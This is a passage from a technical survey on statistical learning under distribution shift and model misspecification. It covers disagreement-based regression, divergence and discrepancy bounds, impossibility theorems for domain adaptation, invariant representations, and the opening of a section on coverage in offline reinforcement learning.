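The same happens with $b=0.4$ and 13,000 examples. The filter keeps only about 130 of them, but these almost always favour $\bar f$, while a fit to the full sample usually picks the bad model. If $\tau$ were zero, the filter would keep every example, the loss of the best $g$ would be the same constant for every $f$, and the method would reduce to ordinary regression.

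### Why the approximation error escapes the factor

The proof takes three steps. Let $\hat L(f;g)$ be the average inside the maximum above and $L(f;g)$ its expected value under the training distribution. Swapping $f$ and $g$ changes the sign of both.

**Step 1: in expectation, no model beats $\bar f$.** The label noise cancels from the difference of losses, so at each input the expected difference between $f$ and $\bar f$ is $(f-f^\star)^2-(\bar f-f^\star)^2$. Wherever the filter keeps an input, this is at least

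$$(\tau-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=\tau^2-2\tau\varepsilon\ge0.$$

Hence $L(f;\bar f)\ge0$ for every $f$, and by the change of sign $L(\bar f;g)\le0$ for every $g$.

**Step 2: the sample averages are reliable.** Now let $\tau\ge3\varepsilon$. On the inputs that the filter keeps, $f$ is at least $2\varepsilon$ from the truth, so the error of $\bar f$ is at most half as large. This makes the variance of each term at most 12 times its mean, and a standard concentration inequality gives, for all $f$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$,

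$$L(f;\bar f)\le2\hat L(f;\bar f)+s,\qquad s=\frac{80\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Swapping the two models turns this into $2\hat L(\bar f;f)\le L(\bar f;f)+s$.

**Step 3: the chosen model does almost as well as $\bar f$.** Since $\hat f$ minimises the worst comparison, its worst comparison is no larger than that of $\bar f$. Therefore

$$L(\hat f;\bar f)\le2\max_g\hat L(\hat f;g)+s\le2\max_g\hat L(\bar f;g)+s\le\max_gL(\bar f;g)+2s\le2s.$$

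To pass to the test distribution, set $\tau=3\varepsilon$ and split the inputs by the size of the final error. Inputs where $\hat f$ is less than $4\varepsilon$ from the truth contribute at most $16\varepsilon^2$ to the test risk. On the others, write the squared error as $\varepsilon^2$ plus an excess. The excess is never negative and averages at most $2s$ in training, so its test average is at most $2Cs$. Altogether,

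$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le17\varepsilon^2+2Cs.$$

Here the density ratio multiplies a quantity that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. In ordinary regression, the ratio multiplies the whole training risk, which levels off at a positive value.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limiting bound is $17\times0.0025=0.0425$, compared with 0.25 for ordinary regression at $C=100$. For finite samples, the bound also includes a statistical term. With two models, 95% confidence and $C=100$, this term is roughly 23,000 divided by $n$, so it falls below 0.01 only after about 2.3 million examples. The constants come from a general proof, and the two-model example needs far less data.

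Amortila and colleagues also bound how often $\hat f$ makes a large error. In the two-model case, the share of training inputs where it is off by 0.2 or more is at most about $6{,}200/n$. With ordinary regression, this share can stay at 1% however large $n$ gets, as it does for the bad model. The bound doesn't limit the size of the errors, so predictions on some rare inputs may still be very inaccurate.

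### How severe the shift must be

The limiting guarantee is $17\varepsilon^2$ for disagreement-based regression and $C\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary regression, so disagreement-based regression has the better worst-case guarantee only when $C$ exceeds 17. In the hospital example from the first section, where $C=50$, a pointwise error of 0.05 would give a limit of 0.0425 for disagreement-based regression and 0.125 for ordinary regression. If no group of patients were more than four times as common in the new hospital as in the training data, ordinary regression would have the better guarantee, 0.01.

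Setting $\tau=2\varepsilon$ lowers the constant to 10, because the split then falls at $3\varepsilon$ and gives $9\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2=10\varepsilon^2$. This also lowers the break-even point. But the variance argument in the second step requires $\tau\ge3\varepsilon$. Without that argument, the statistical term becomes $C\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$, and halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

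These comparisons are between guarantees, and either method may perform better than its bound. Amortila and colleagues leave open how common amplification is in practice, what the smallest constant is that any method could achieve, and whether a smaller constant requires slower learning.

Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, determine the best constant for a related problem, which uses average absolute error and has no shift. Their method also scores each model by its worst comparison with another model. The comparison between $f$ and $h$ is the average of $(y-f(x))$ times the sign of $h(x)-f(x)$, which is large when the labels tend to lie on the same side of $f$ as $h$. For any two models, the comparisons in both directions add up to the average distance between their predictions. They use this identity to show that the chosen model has at most three times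 the best error in the class, plus a term that vanishes with data. They also prove that no proper learner can guarantee a factor below three at a rate that holds for all distributions.

Even without a shift, then, choosing within the class can result in a factor above one. But their method does not protect against a shift. In the example with $b=0.5$, the worst comparison is 0.005 for the bad model and 0.049 for the good one, so the method picks the bad model. That model does have the lower average absolute error in training, 0.005 against 0.05, but it is the wrong choice for a test distribution that concentrates on the short interval.

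### Weaker assumptions

The result assumes that $\bar f$ is accurate at every input. A small average error in training is not enough, as with the two age groups in the first section. If the class contains only $f_{\text{bad}}$, every proper learner must output it, and its error is amplified in full. In Ge and colleagues' earlier example, maximum likelihood converges to the wrong model, but that class also lacks a pointwise accurate model. The example therefore did not show that ordinary regression can fail when the class contains one.

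Even a small exception can greatly increase the test risk. Suppose $\bar f$ is within 0.05 of the truth except on 0.1% of training inputs, where it errs by 0.5. With $C=100$, the adversary can place 10% of the test inputs there, which raises the test risk of $\bar f$ itself from 0.0025 to 0.027.

If the density ratio has no upper limit, ordinary regression loses its guarantee, however accurate the model class is. With $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $C=10{,}000$, the two-model construction still produces a test risk of almost 0.25, because the bad model can err by nearly 0.5 on one input in ten thousand.

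Disagreement-based regression copes better, because its guarantee under the training distribution does not involve $C$. Let $A$ be the set of inputs where $\hat f$ is at least $4\varepsilon$ from the truth, and let $d_2$ be the second moment of the density ratio, as in the previous section. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the test probability of $A$ by $\sqrt{d_2\,P_{\text{train}}(A)}$. Squared errors are at most 4, so

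$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le16\varepsilon^2+4\sqrt{d_2\,P_{\text{train}}(A)}.$$

If $d_2$ is finite, the last term goes to zero at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If $d_2$ is infinite, the test probability of $A$ still goes to zero, though possibly very slowly, as long as the training density is positive wherever the test density is. Liu and Guo's capped weights also handle unbounded ratios in a misspecified class, but only if the ratio is known.

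In practice the learner does not know $\varepsilon$ either, so it cannot set $\tau=3\varepsilon$. If $\tau$ is too small, the method behaves like ordinary regression again. Setting $\tau$ too large is safe but increases the limiting bound, which is $(\tau+\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\tau=0.5$, the bound is 0.305, worse than ordinary regression at $C=100$.

Amortila and colleagues choose the threshold from the data. They run the method for thresholds $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$ and so on, each time keeping every model whose worst comparison is close to zero. They lower the threshold as long as all the sets so far share a model, then return one of the shared models. Because $\bar f$ probably belongs to every set with $\tau\ge3\varepsilon$, the search should reach the smallest power of two that is at least $3\varepsilon$. Rounding to powers of two can nearly double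 the threshold, which raises the constant from 17 to as much as 50. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the threshold rounds up from 0.15 to 0.25, which raises the bound from 0.0425 to 0.0925.

### The cost of computing it

If there are only finitely many inputs, a learner with enough data can average the labels at each one and ignore the model class, so amplification in this setting does not come from a lack of information. But averaging requires many examples of every input, and in a collection of photographs hardly any input occurs twice. By contrast, the number of examples that disagreement-based regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the model class.

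However, the method is hard to compute. The filter switches on and off abruptly as the models change, so the usual gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the minimum. A learner could try all pairs of models, but even a small network with 1,000 two-valued weights has $2^{1000}$ possible settings, which is too many to search. The data requirement is still manageable because it depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 693.

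Nobody appears to have since found an efficient version of the method, or proved that one is impossible for this regression problem. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) does prove a computational barrier of this type for next-token prediction. The method is still useful in theoretical work. In reinforcement learning, for instance, Amortila and colleagues substitute it for ordinary regression inside existing algorithms.

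### Classes that cannot concentrate their errors

The two-model example depends on a predictor that is exact except on a short interval, where it is badly wrong. Many model classes contain no such predictor. For example, a straight line cannot be far off on 1% of an interval and accurate on the rest.

For the parabola of the previous section, with training inputs uniform on $[0,1]$, ordinary regression converges to $x-\tfrac16$. This line stays within $1/6$ of $x^2$ on that interval, so its test risk is at most $1/36$ (0.028) for every test distribution there. The line with the smallest maximum error, $x-\tfrac18$, has $\varepsilon^2=1/64$ (0.016). The amplification is therefore below 2, even if all test inputs fall on a single point.

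A similar bound holds whenever some line stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on $[0,1]$. The fitted line then differs from that line by at most $\varepsilon$ in root mean square. A line with root mean square $\varepsilon$ on the interval never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, so the fit is within $3\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere and its test risk is at most $9\varepsilon^2$.

Richer classes allow more concentration. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, analyse kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth functions by solving a linear system and is therefore easy to compute. They bound its error at any input by terms for noise and complexity plus about $(\Lambda+1)\varepsilon$. The Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can magnify a small disturbance of the true function.

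When the kernel's basis functions are bounded by 1, $\Lambda$ is at most the square root of the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent features the fit can use. Learners usually relax the regularisation as data accumulate, which raises this dimension, so this general bound allows the amplification to grow with the sample size. For some kernels on one-dimensional inputs, Maran and Szepesvári prove that it grows only logarithmically. If the effective dimension is $\tau^{-1/2}$, where $\tau$ now stands for the regularisation strength, reducing $\tau$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ raises the general bound from 10 to 100 but the logarithmic one only from about 9 to 18, ignoring constants. The result covers periodic kernels whose weights decrease with frequency, but it does not automatically extend to the same kernels in their ordinary, non-periodic form.

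Structure can also help when a shift affects some features more than others. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, consider a truth of the form $f^\star(u)+g^\star(v)$, where $u$ stands for simple features and $v$ for complex ones. For a walking robot, $u$ might be the weight of its load and $v$ a camera image of the terrain. Let $C_{uv}$ be the largest density ratio for the two together and $C_v$ the largest for $v$ alone. Simchowitz and colleagues show that

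$$R_{\text{test}}\le2\big(C_{uv}\,R_{\text{train}}^{\,u}+C_v\,R_{\text{train}}\big),$$

where $R_{\text{train}}^{\,u}$ is the training error in the simple component, not counting any part that a function of $v$ could cancel. If $C_{uv}=100$, $C_v=2$, the total training risk is 0.01 and the simple component accounts for 0.0001 of it, the bound is 0.06. The usual inequality gives 1.

The improvement depends on learning the simple component more accurately than the whole. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary regression does so when the class for $u$ is much smaller than the class for $v$, under some further conditions. In their experiments on synthetic data, image recognition and imitation learning, neural networks were also more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones.

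Their learning rates assume that the class contains the truth, so the reduced effect of the shift applies only to statistical error, not to approximation error. The inequality requires only that the truth is a sum of the two components. For a misspecified class, it would still multiply errors in the complex component by at most $2C_v$, but any error in the simple component that does not vanish with more data would carry the larger factor $2C_{uv}$.

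## Bounds from the distance between distributions, and what unlabelled test data cannot settle

The density-ratio bounds in the previous section multiply the training risk by the size of the shift. Other bounds add a penalty instead, so the test error is at most the training error plus some distance between the two distributions. This penalty can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. But it does not shrink with more training data, and the distances a learner can estimate from unlabelled test inputs do not account for the labels.

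### A bound from information theory

Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, bound the generalisation gap, the average amount by which a learned model's test loss exceeds its loss on the training sample. Let $g$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution, taken over inputs and labels together. Let $r$ be the mutual information between the training sample and the learned model. It is zero for a learner that ignores its data and large for one that memorises them. Finally, let $s$ be the sub-Gaussian parameter of the loss under the test distribution, which limits how widely the loss can vary. For losses between 0 and 1, $s=1/2$ always works. The bound is

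$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{2s^2g+\frac{2s^2r}{n}}.$$

When $g=0$, the bound is an earlier result of Xu and Raginsky. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and $g=0.02$, the bound never falls below 0.1, however large the sample. The bound behaves as follows for a learner with $r=20$:

| Training examples | Bound with $g=0.02$ | Bound with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
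| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

At 1,000 examples, $r/n$ equals $g$, and even unlimited additional data can lower the bound only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This is because more samples give a more precise picture of the training distribution but no information about how the test distribution differs from it. Masiha and colleagues infer that there is an optimal number of samples, and that a learner gains little by keeping $r$ below about $ng$. With 10,000 examples, $ng$ is 200, so the model could contain 200 units of information about the sample before overfitting mattered as much as the shift.

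A real shift can raise the error rate by about as much as the floor of 0.1. Suppose 50% of the training patients and 60% of the test patients are over eighty. Then $g$ is about 0.02. A model that is wrong about every patient over eighty and right about everyone else has an error rate of 0.5 in training and 0.6 in the test.

### Overfitting as compression

The proof uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest average distortion that lossy compression can achieve when the compressed version carries at most $r$ units of information about the original. Masiha and colleagues treat the training sample as the original and the model as its compressed version, and define the distortion as training loss minus test loss. The learner that overfits most for a given $r$ is therefore the best compressor, and the rate-distortion function with its sign changed is the sharpest bound on test loss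 minus training loss available from $r$ and the two distributions.

The first step towards a formula is to let the learner return a separate model for each training example, which can only increase the largest possible gap. Because the examples are independent, the amounts of information about each one add up to at most $r$, and the gap is largest when these amounts are equal. It is therefore enough to study one example $Z$ and one model $W$ with mutual information $I(W;Z)\le r/n$.

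They then compare the actual pair $(W,Z)$ with an artificial pair, in which $Z$ comes from the test distribution and is independent of $W$. The divergence between the two pairs is exactly $I(W;Z)+g$. The expected loss of the artificial pair is the test loss. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which limits how much an average can change between two distributions a given divergence apart, yields for every $t>0$

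$$\mathbb E\big[L_{\text{test}}(W)-\ell(W,Z)\big]\le\frac{I(W;Z)+g}{t}+\frac{ts^2}{2},$$

where $L_{\text{test}}(W)$ is the expected test loss of $W$. The best choice of $t$ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{2s^2(I(W;Z)+g)}$, which is the bound.

The formula is convenient but can be far from the rate-distortion function. In one toy problem, the model and the single training example are each 0 or 1, the loss is their product, and there is no shift. The gap is then at most 1/4, even if the example can be recovered exactly from the model, but the formula gives a bound of 0.59.

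### What the floor implies

Masiha and colleagues also give a lower bound, because an upper bound can level off even if the error keeps falling. Let $\Delta$ be the average amount by which the learned model's expected loss is higher under the test distribution than under the training distribution. The gap is at least $\Delta$ minus a correction of order $1/\sqrt n$, so if $\Delta$ stays positive, more data will not close the gap.

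Their correction grows like $e^r$. With losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, it is already 0.24 at $r=5$. The printed proof also factorises an expectation over the $n$ examples as if each had its own model, which is not valid in general. For losses between 0 and 1 there is an easy repair, because Xu and Raginsky's bound, applied to the training distribution alone, gives

$$\text{gap}\ge\Delta-\sqrt{\frac{r}{2n}}.$$

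With $\Delta=0.1$, $r=20$ and 10,000 examples, the gap is at least 0.068.

For empirical risk minimisation, Masiha and colleagues bound both the gap and the excess loss relative to the best available model. If the information term grows more slowly than $n$, their bound on the excess tends to $2\sqrt{2s^2D_2}$, where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that puts more weight on large density ratios. For the shift from 50% to 60% old patients, this limit is 0.29. The true worst case is 0.2, which occurs when one model errs on exactly the old patients and another on exactly the young ones. Both have an error rate of 0.5 in training, but their test error rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If the class contains the truth and only the inputs shift, the excess goes to zero, as the first section showed, but the bound stays at 0.29 because it does not depend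 on whether the class is misspecified.

Masiha and colleagues treat misspecification separately and define it differently. A learner has a guarantee for some family of data distributions, but the data come from a distribution outside the family, at divergence at most $g$ from one of its members. There is no shift between training and test. They assume that the learner is uniformly stable, meaning that replacing example $i$ changes the loss at any point by at most $\beta_i$. Its excess loss is then at most the guaranteed value plus

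$$\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i+2\sqrt{2s^2g}.$$

The argument pairs each real example with one from the nearby member of the family. The guarantee covers the model trained on the paired sample. Replacing that sample with the real examples adds at most the sum of the $\beta_i$ to the bound, and moving to the real distribution adds $\sqrt{2s^2g}$ for the learned model and again for the best model. For $g=0.02$ and losses between 0 and 1, these last two terms total 0.2. If $\beta_i=0.5/n$, the sum is 0.5 for every sample size, but this is pessimistic. We can choose the pairs to coincide at least 90% of the time, so the replacements typically add about 0.05. A second bound in the paper uses this, but it contains another term that exceeds 1 at 95% confidence, which makes it useless for losses between 0 and 1.

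### Counting only the differences that the class can detect

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that no finite sample is enough to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence accurately without assumptions about the distributions. The divergence also counts differences that don't affect any model in the class. Suppose 200 points lie evenly spaced on a line, with training inputs uniform on the even-numbered points and test inputs uniform on the odd-numbered ones. The two distributions never produce the same input, so the divergence is infinite. Yet if the class consists of thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, any two thresholds disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, and every interval contains almost the same share of both distributions.

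Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define a distance that ignores such differences. The discrepancy is

$$\text{disc}=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[\ell(h(x),h'(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(h(x),h'(x))\big]\Big|.$$

In classification, this is the largest change between the two distributions in how often two members of the class disagree. For the alternating points it is 0.01. The definition involves no labels, so a learner can estimate this quantity from unlabelled inputs if the class has finite VC dimension. For thresholds, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' bound allows 0.19 for sampling error at 95% confidence. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing the estimate can be intractable even for simple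 classes.

Write $\text{err}$ for the error rate. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is

$$\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\text{disc}+\lambda,\qquad\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[\text{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\text{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big].$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error of the best single model on both distributions. Call that model $h^*$. If $h$ errs on a test input, then either $h^*$ errs there too or the two disagree, so

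$$\begin{aligned}\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h)&\le\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h^*)+P_{\text{test}}(h\ne h^*)\\&\le\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h^*)+P_{\text{train}}(h\ne h^*)+\text{disc}\\&\le\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h^*)+\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\text{err}_{\text{train}}(h^*)+\text{disc}.\end{aligned}$$

The same argument works for average absolute error, so we can check the bound on the previous section's two-model example, with $C=100$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $b=0.5$. The bad model has a training error of 0.005, the discrepancy is 0.396 and the joint error is 0.1. These add up to a bound of 0.501, and the bad model's actual test error is 0.5.

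Different distances rank the same shifts very differently:

| Shift | Largest density ratio | Divergence $g$ | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old patients rise from 50% to 60% | 1.2 | 0.02 | at most 0.1 |
| Training data omit a group that makes up 2% of test inputs | infinite | 0.02 | at most 0.02 |
| Two-model example | 100 | infinite | 0.396 |
| Alternating points, thresholds | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |

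A density ratio can be infinite because of a group of inputs too small to matter much when losses are bounded. The divergence in this direction stays finite in that case, but it becomes infinite whenever the training data include inputs that never occur in the test, even though such inputs do no harm by themselves. The discrepancy avoids both problems, but it does not detect differences in labels, or differences in inputs that do not change how much any two models in the class disagree. Many other distances have been proposed, and *Adaptive Sample Aggregation In Transfer Learning* (2024) shows that a single procedure can adapt to a large family of them at once.

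### Misspecification across two distributions

The joint error measures misspecification for the pair of distributions. It is zero when one model in the class is right on both. It is at least the sum of the best training error and the best test error, and it can be much greater. For example, let the label be 0 at every even-numbered point and 1 at every odd-numbered point. Each distribution has a threshold that fits it perfectly, but no threshold fits both, and $\lambda=0.99$. The model that always predicts 0 has no training error, so the bound on its test error is $0+0.01+0.99=1$, which equals its actual test error.

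Mansour and colleagues split the term differently. Let $h_{\text{tr}}$ and $h_{\text{te}}$ be the best models for the two distributions. Then

$$\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\text{err}_{\text{test}}(h_{\text{te}})+P_{\text{train}}(h\ne h_{\text{tr}})+\text{disc}+P_{\text{train}}(h_{\text{tr}}\ne h_{\text{te}}).$$

Neither bound is always better, but this one is tighter for a misspecified class when the shift is mild. If there is no shift and the best model errs on 10% of inputs, this bound on that model's error is 0.1, while the joint-error bound is $0.1+0.2=0.3$. Stavropoulos lowers the 0.3 to 0.2 by having the learner minimise a different quantity, $e(h)$. This is the maximum, over all $f$ in the class, of the disagreement between $h$ and $f$ on test inputs minus the training error of $f$. Taking $f=h^*$ shows that the test error of $h$ is at most $e(h)+\lambda$. Existing algorithms can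 reduce $e(h)$ to about the discrepancy, so the separate training-error term disappears.

For kernel regression, Mansour and colleagues compare the model that a regularised fit produces from training data with the one it would produce from labelled test data. When the class is misspecified, their bound on the difference between the two models' squared losses at any input includes the root-mean-square errors of $h_{\text{te}}$ on the two samples, divided by the regularisation strength. If these errors add up to 0.01, the regularisation strength is 0.1 and the remaining constants are 1, the bound is 0.4 even when the discrepancy is zero.

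All of these bounds contain a quantity that depends on test labels. Practitioners often hope it is small, since they usually reuse a model only when they think the two tasks have something in common.

### Two worlds with the same data

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that unlabelled test inputs cannot show whether this hope is justified. In the example of the alternating points, a learner sees even-numbered points, all with label 0, and odd-numbered points without labels. It would see exactly the same data whether the odd-numbered points all had label 0 or all had label 1, so it cannot tell which is true.

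The joint error is 0 in one world and 0.99 in the other, so no procedure can estimate it from these data. No procedure can predict well in both worlds either, because its two test errors sum to 1, as with the unseen patients over eighty in the first section. At least one of the errors is therefore 1/2 or more, which is no better than random guessing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a general version for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. They show that for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling rule gives a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

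In both worlds, the discrepancy is only 0.01, the class contains a perfect model for the test distribution, and a single labelling rule applies to all the points, so this is covariate shift. But covariate shift places no restriction on the test labels here, because no input occurs in both distributions.

A learner could tell the worlds apart if the training distribution sometimes produced odd-numbered points. It could average the labels at each point, as in the previous section, but in large domains this takes unrealistic amounts of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total sample size may have to grow with the size of the domain, even under very strong assumptions about the shift and with a small class that contains a perfect model for the test task. In some of these settings, most of the sample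 can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the number of labelled examples needed then depends only on the VC dimension, in the usual way.

A single labelled test point would show which of the two worlds is real. When a few test labels are available, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues minimise a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the test error and $1-\alpha$ on the training error. This objective differs from the test error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\text{disc}+\lambda)$, which is 0.06 when $\text{disc}+\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$. This weighting also makes the objective noisier, because most of the weight is on the small test sample.

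### Reweighting can raise the joint error

The discrepancy depends on the training distribution, so a learner can reduce it by reweighting its examples. Mansour and colleagues choose the weights by minimising the discrepancy, without estimating density ratios. For thresholds on a line, the solution gives each training point a weight proportional to the number of test points between it and the next training point. But if two models in the class disagree exactly on a region that holds 30% of the test inputs and no training inputs, the discrepancy is at least 0.3 under every weighting.

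Lower discrepancy does not guarantee lower test error. In an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, training inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Test inputs are uniform on $[0.9,1]$. An unweighted fit puts the threshold at 0.7, which costs only the top tenth of the training inputs, and therefore predicts 0 on every test input. A reweighted fit uses only the training examples in $[0.9,1]$ and predicts 1. The outcome depends on the test labels:

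| Test labels | Unweighted test error | Reweighted test error | Joint error before | Joint error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| all 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Reweighting lowers the discrepancy from 0.9 to 0 in both cases, and the learner's data are the same in both. Covariate shift rules out the second case here, because the same inputs would have different labels in training and test. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues avoid this conflict by alternating training and test points within $[0.9,1]$, as on the line of 200 points. Both cases then satisfy covariate shift and have a small joint error before reweighting, but every learner still fails in one of them.

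So neither a small joint error nor a small discrepancy is enough by itself, even under covariate shift. If both are small, ordinary empirical risk minimisation succeeds.

### Matching representations

Many methods for adapting neural networks try to eliminate the discrepancy by learning new features. One part of the network maps inputs to features with the same distribution in training and test, and another part predicts labels from those features. The methods minimise the training error and the discrepancy. The joint error also depends on the features, so it can rise while the network learns, but the methods treat it as fixed. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), for instance, describes it as an irreducible constant.

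*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the joint error rises from 0 to 1. Training inputs are uniform on $[-1,0]$ and have label 1 above $-1/2$. Test inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$ and have label 1 below $3/2$. A classifier that predicts 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every test input makes both distributions uniform on $[0,1]$, but every point now has opposite labels in training and test. A classifier with no training error is therefore wrong on every test input. For the class of intervals, the discrepancy falls from 1 to 0 as the joint error rises, so the bound has the same total as before. But the learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, whereas estimating the joint error requires test labels.

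*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion, with an example in which the methods' objective is as low as possible but the test error is arbitrarily bad.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a bound that replaces the joint error with the average difference between the two labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They state it for every class, but the alternating points are a counterexample. If training points are labelled 0 and test points 1, a single rule gives all the labels, so the new term is zero. The bound for the model that always predicts 0 would then be 0.01, but its test error is 1. The bound holds if the class contains both labelling rules, but the new term cannot replace the joint error when the class is misspecified.

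Different label frequencies cause trouble of their own. Suppose 10% of patients in the training hospital have a disease, against 50% in the test hospital. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier built on them diagnoses the disease equally often in both. Its two error rates must then sum to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers imperfect matching. With $d_{\text{labels}}$ and $d_{\text{features}}$ for the Jensen–Shannon distances (a symmetric measure between 0 and 1) between the label distributions and between the feature distributions,

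$$\text{err}_{\text{train}}+\text{err}_{\text{test}}\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\text{labels}}-d_{\text{features}}\big)^2$$

whenever $d_{\text{labels}}$ is the larger. For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features it gives only 0.07. In the interval example it gives 0, since half the labels are 1 in both distributions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose there.

Their experiments used a domain-adversarial network, a standard method of this kind, to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits with different label frequencies. In all four transfer tasks, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although the experiments did not measure the joint error, and adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons. *Joint Contrastive Learning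 for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites more direct evidence from earlier work, which found that the lowest joint error was much higher on the features of such a network than on those of an ordinary pre-trained one. Stopping training when test accuracy peaks would avoid the decline, but a learner without test labels cannot directly observe the peak.

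## Approximate value functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Many methods predict the long-run reward of each action, which turns the task into a series of regressions. The learner itself then causes the shift between training and test distributions, because its choices determine where its predictions need to be accurate.

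### Values and backups

In state $s$ the learner takes action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted total of future rewards after each state and action. The value function $Q^\star$ of the best policy satisfies

$$Q^\star(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^\star(s',a')\big].$$

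Substituting any other function $f$ into the right-hand side gives its Bellman backup $\mathcal Tf$. The backup predicts a value from the immediate reward and $f$'s prediction for the next state. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. It estimates the backup by regression, using $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ as the label, so any errors in $f$ carry over into the labels.

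The model class can be misspecified by lacking $Q^\star$, or by containing a function $f$ but not its backup $\mathcal Tf$. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, points out that more data do not reduce the bias from backups outside the class, and that this bias can grow exponentially with the horizon.

A two-state example shows such growth. State 1 gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to state 2, which gives no reward and leads back to itself. Each state has only one action, and the true values are 0.01 and 0. The function class predicts $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2. Its best member, $\theta=1/300$, is off by only 0.0067 in each state. If $\gamma=0.9$ and all recorded transitions start in state 1, each backup replaces $\theta$ with $0.01+0.9\times2\theta$. Ten backups starting from $\theta=0$ raise the predicted value of state 2 to 8.9.

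### The distribution that the learned policy creates

A learner that learns $f$ follows the policy $\pi_f$, which takes the action with the highest predicted value. This policy therefore tends to choose actions that $f$ overrates, and these may be rare in the data. Its choices also change which states it reaches afterwards. If the recorded decisions were coin flips between two actions, any particular sequence of ten choices had probability $1/1024$, but the learned policy may follow that sequence every time. If every sequence leads to a different state, the density ratio at the final state is 1,024. The ratio is smaller if many sequences lead to the same state.

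Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, and $d^\pi$ the distribution of states and actions that it visits, with later steps discounted. Unrolling the definition of the backup step by step gives, for the best policy $\pi^\star$,

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_f)\le\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^\star}}[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_f}}[f-\mathcal Tf]\Big).$$

The Bellman error $f-\mathcal Tf$ thus has to be small on the states and actions that $\pi^\star$ and $\pi_f$ visit, but the data may come from neither policy.

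### Two measures of coverage

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the recorded states and actions. Concentrability, $C_{\text{conc}}$, is the largest density ratio between $d^\pi$ and $\mu$ over all policies that the learner might output. It plays the same role here as $C$ did in the earlier sections.

The Bellman transfer coefficient, $C_{\text{transfer}}$, compares prediction errors instead of densities. For each $f$ in the class, let $g_f$ be a member that is close to $\mathcal Tf$ everywhere. The coefficient is the largest value, over all $f$ and all policies, of

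$$\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[(f-g_f)^2]}{\mathbb E_\mu[(f-g_f)^2]}.$$

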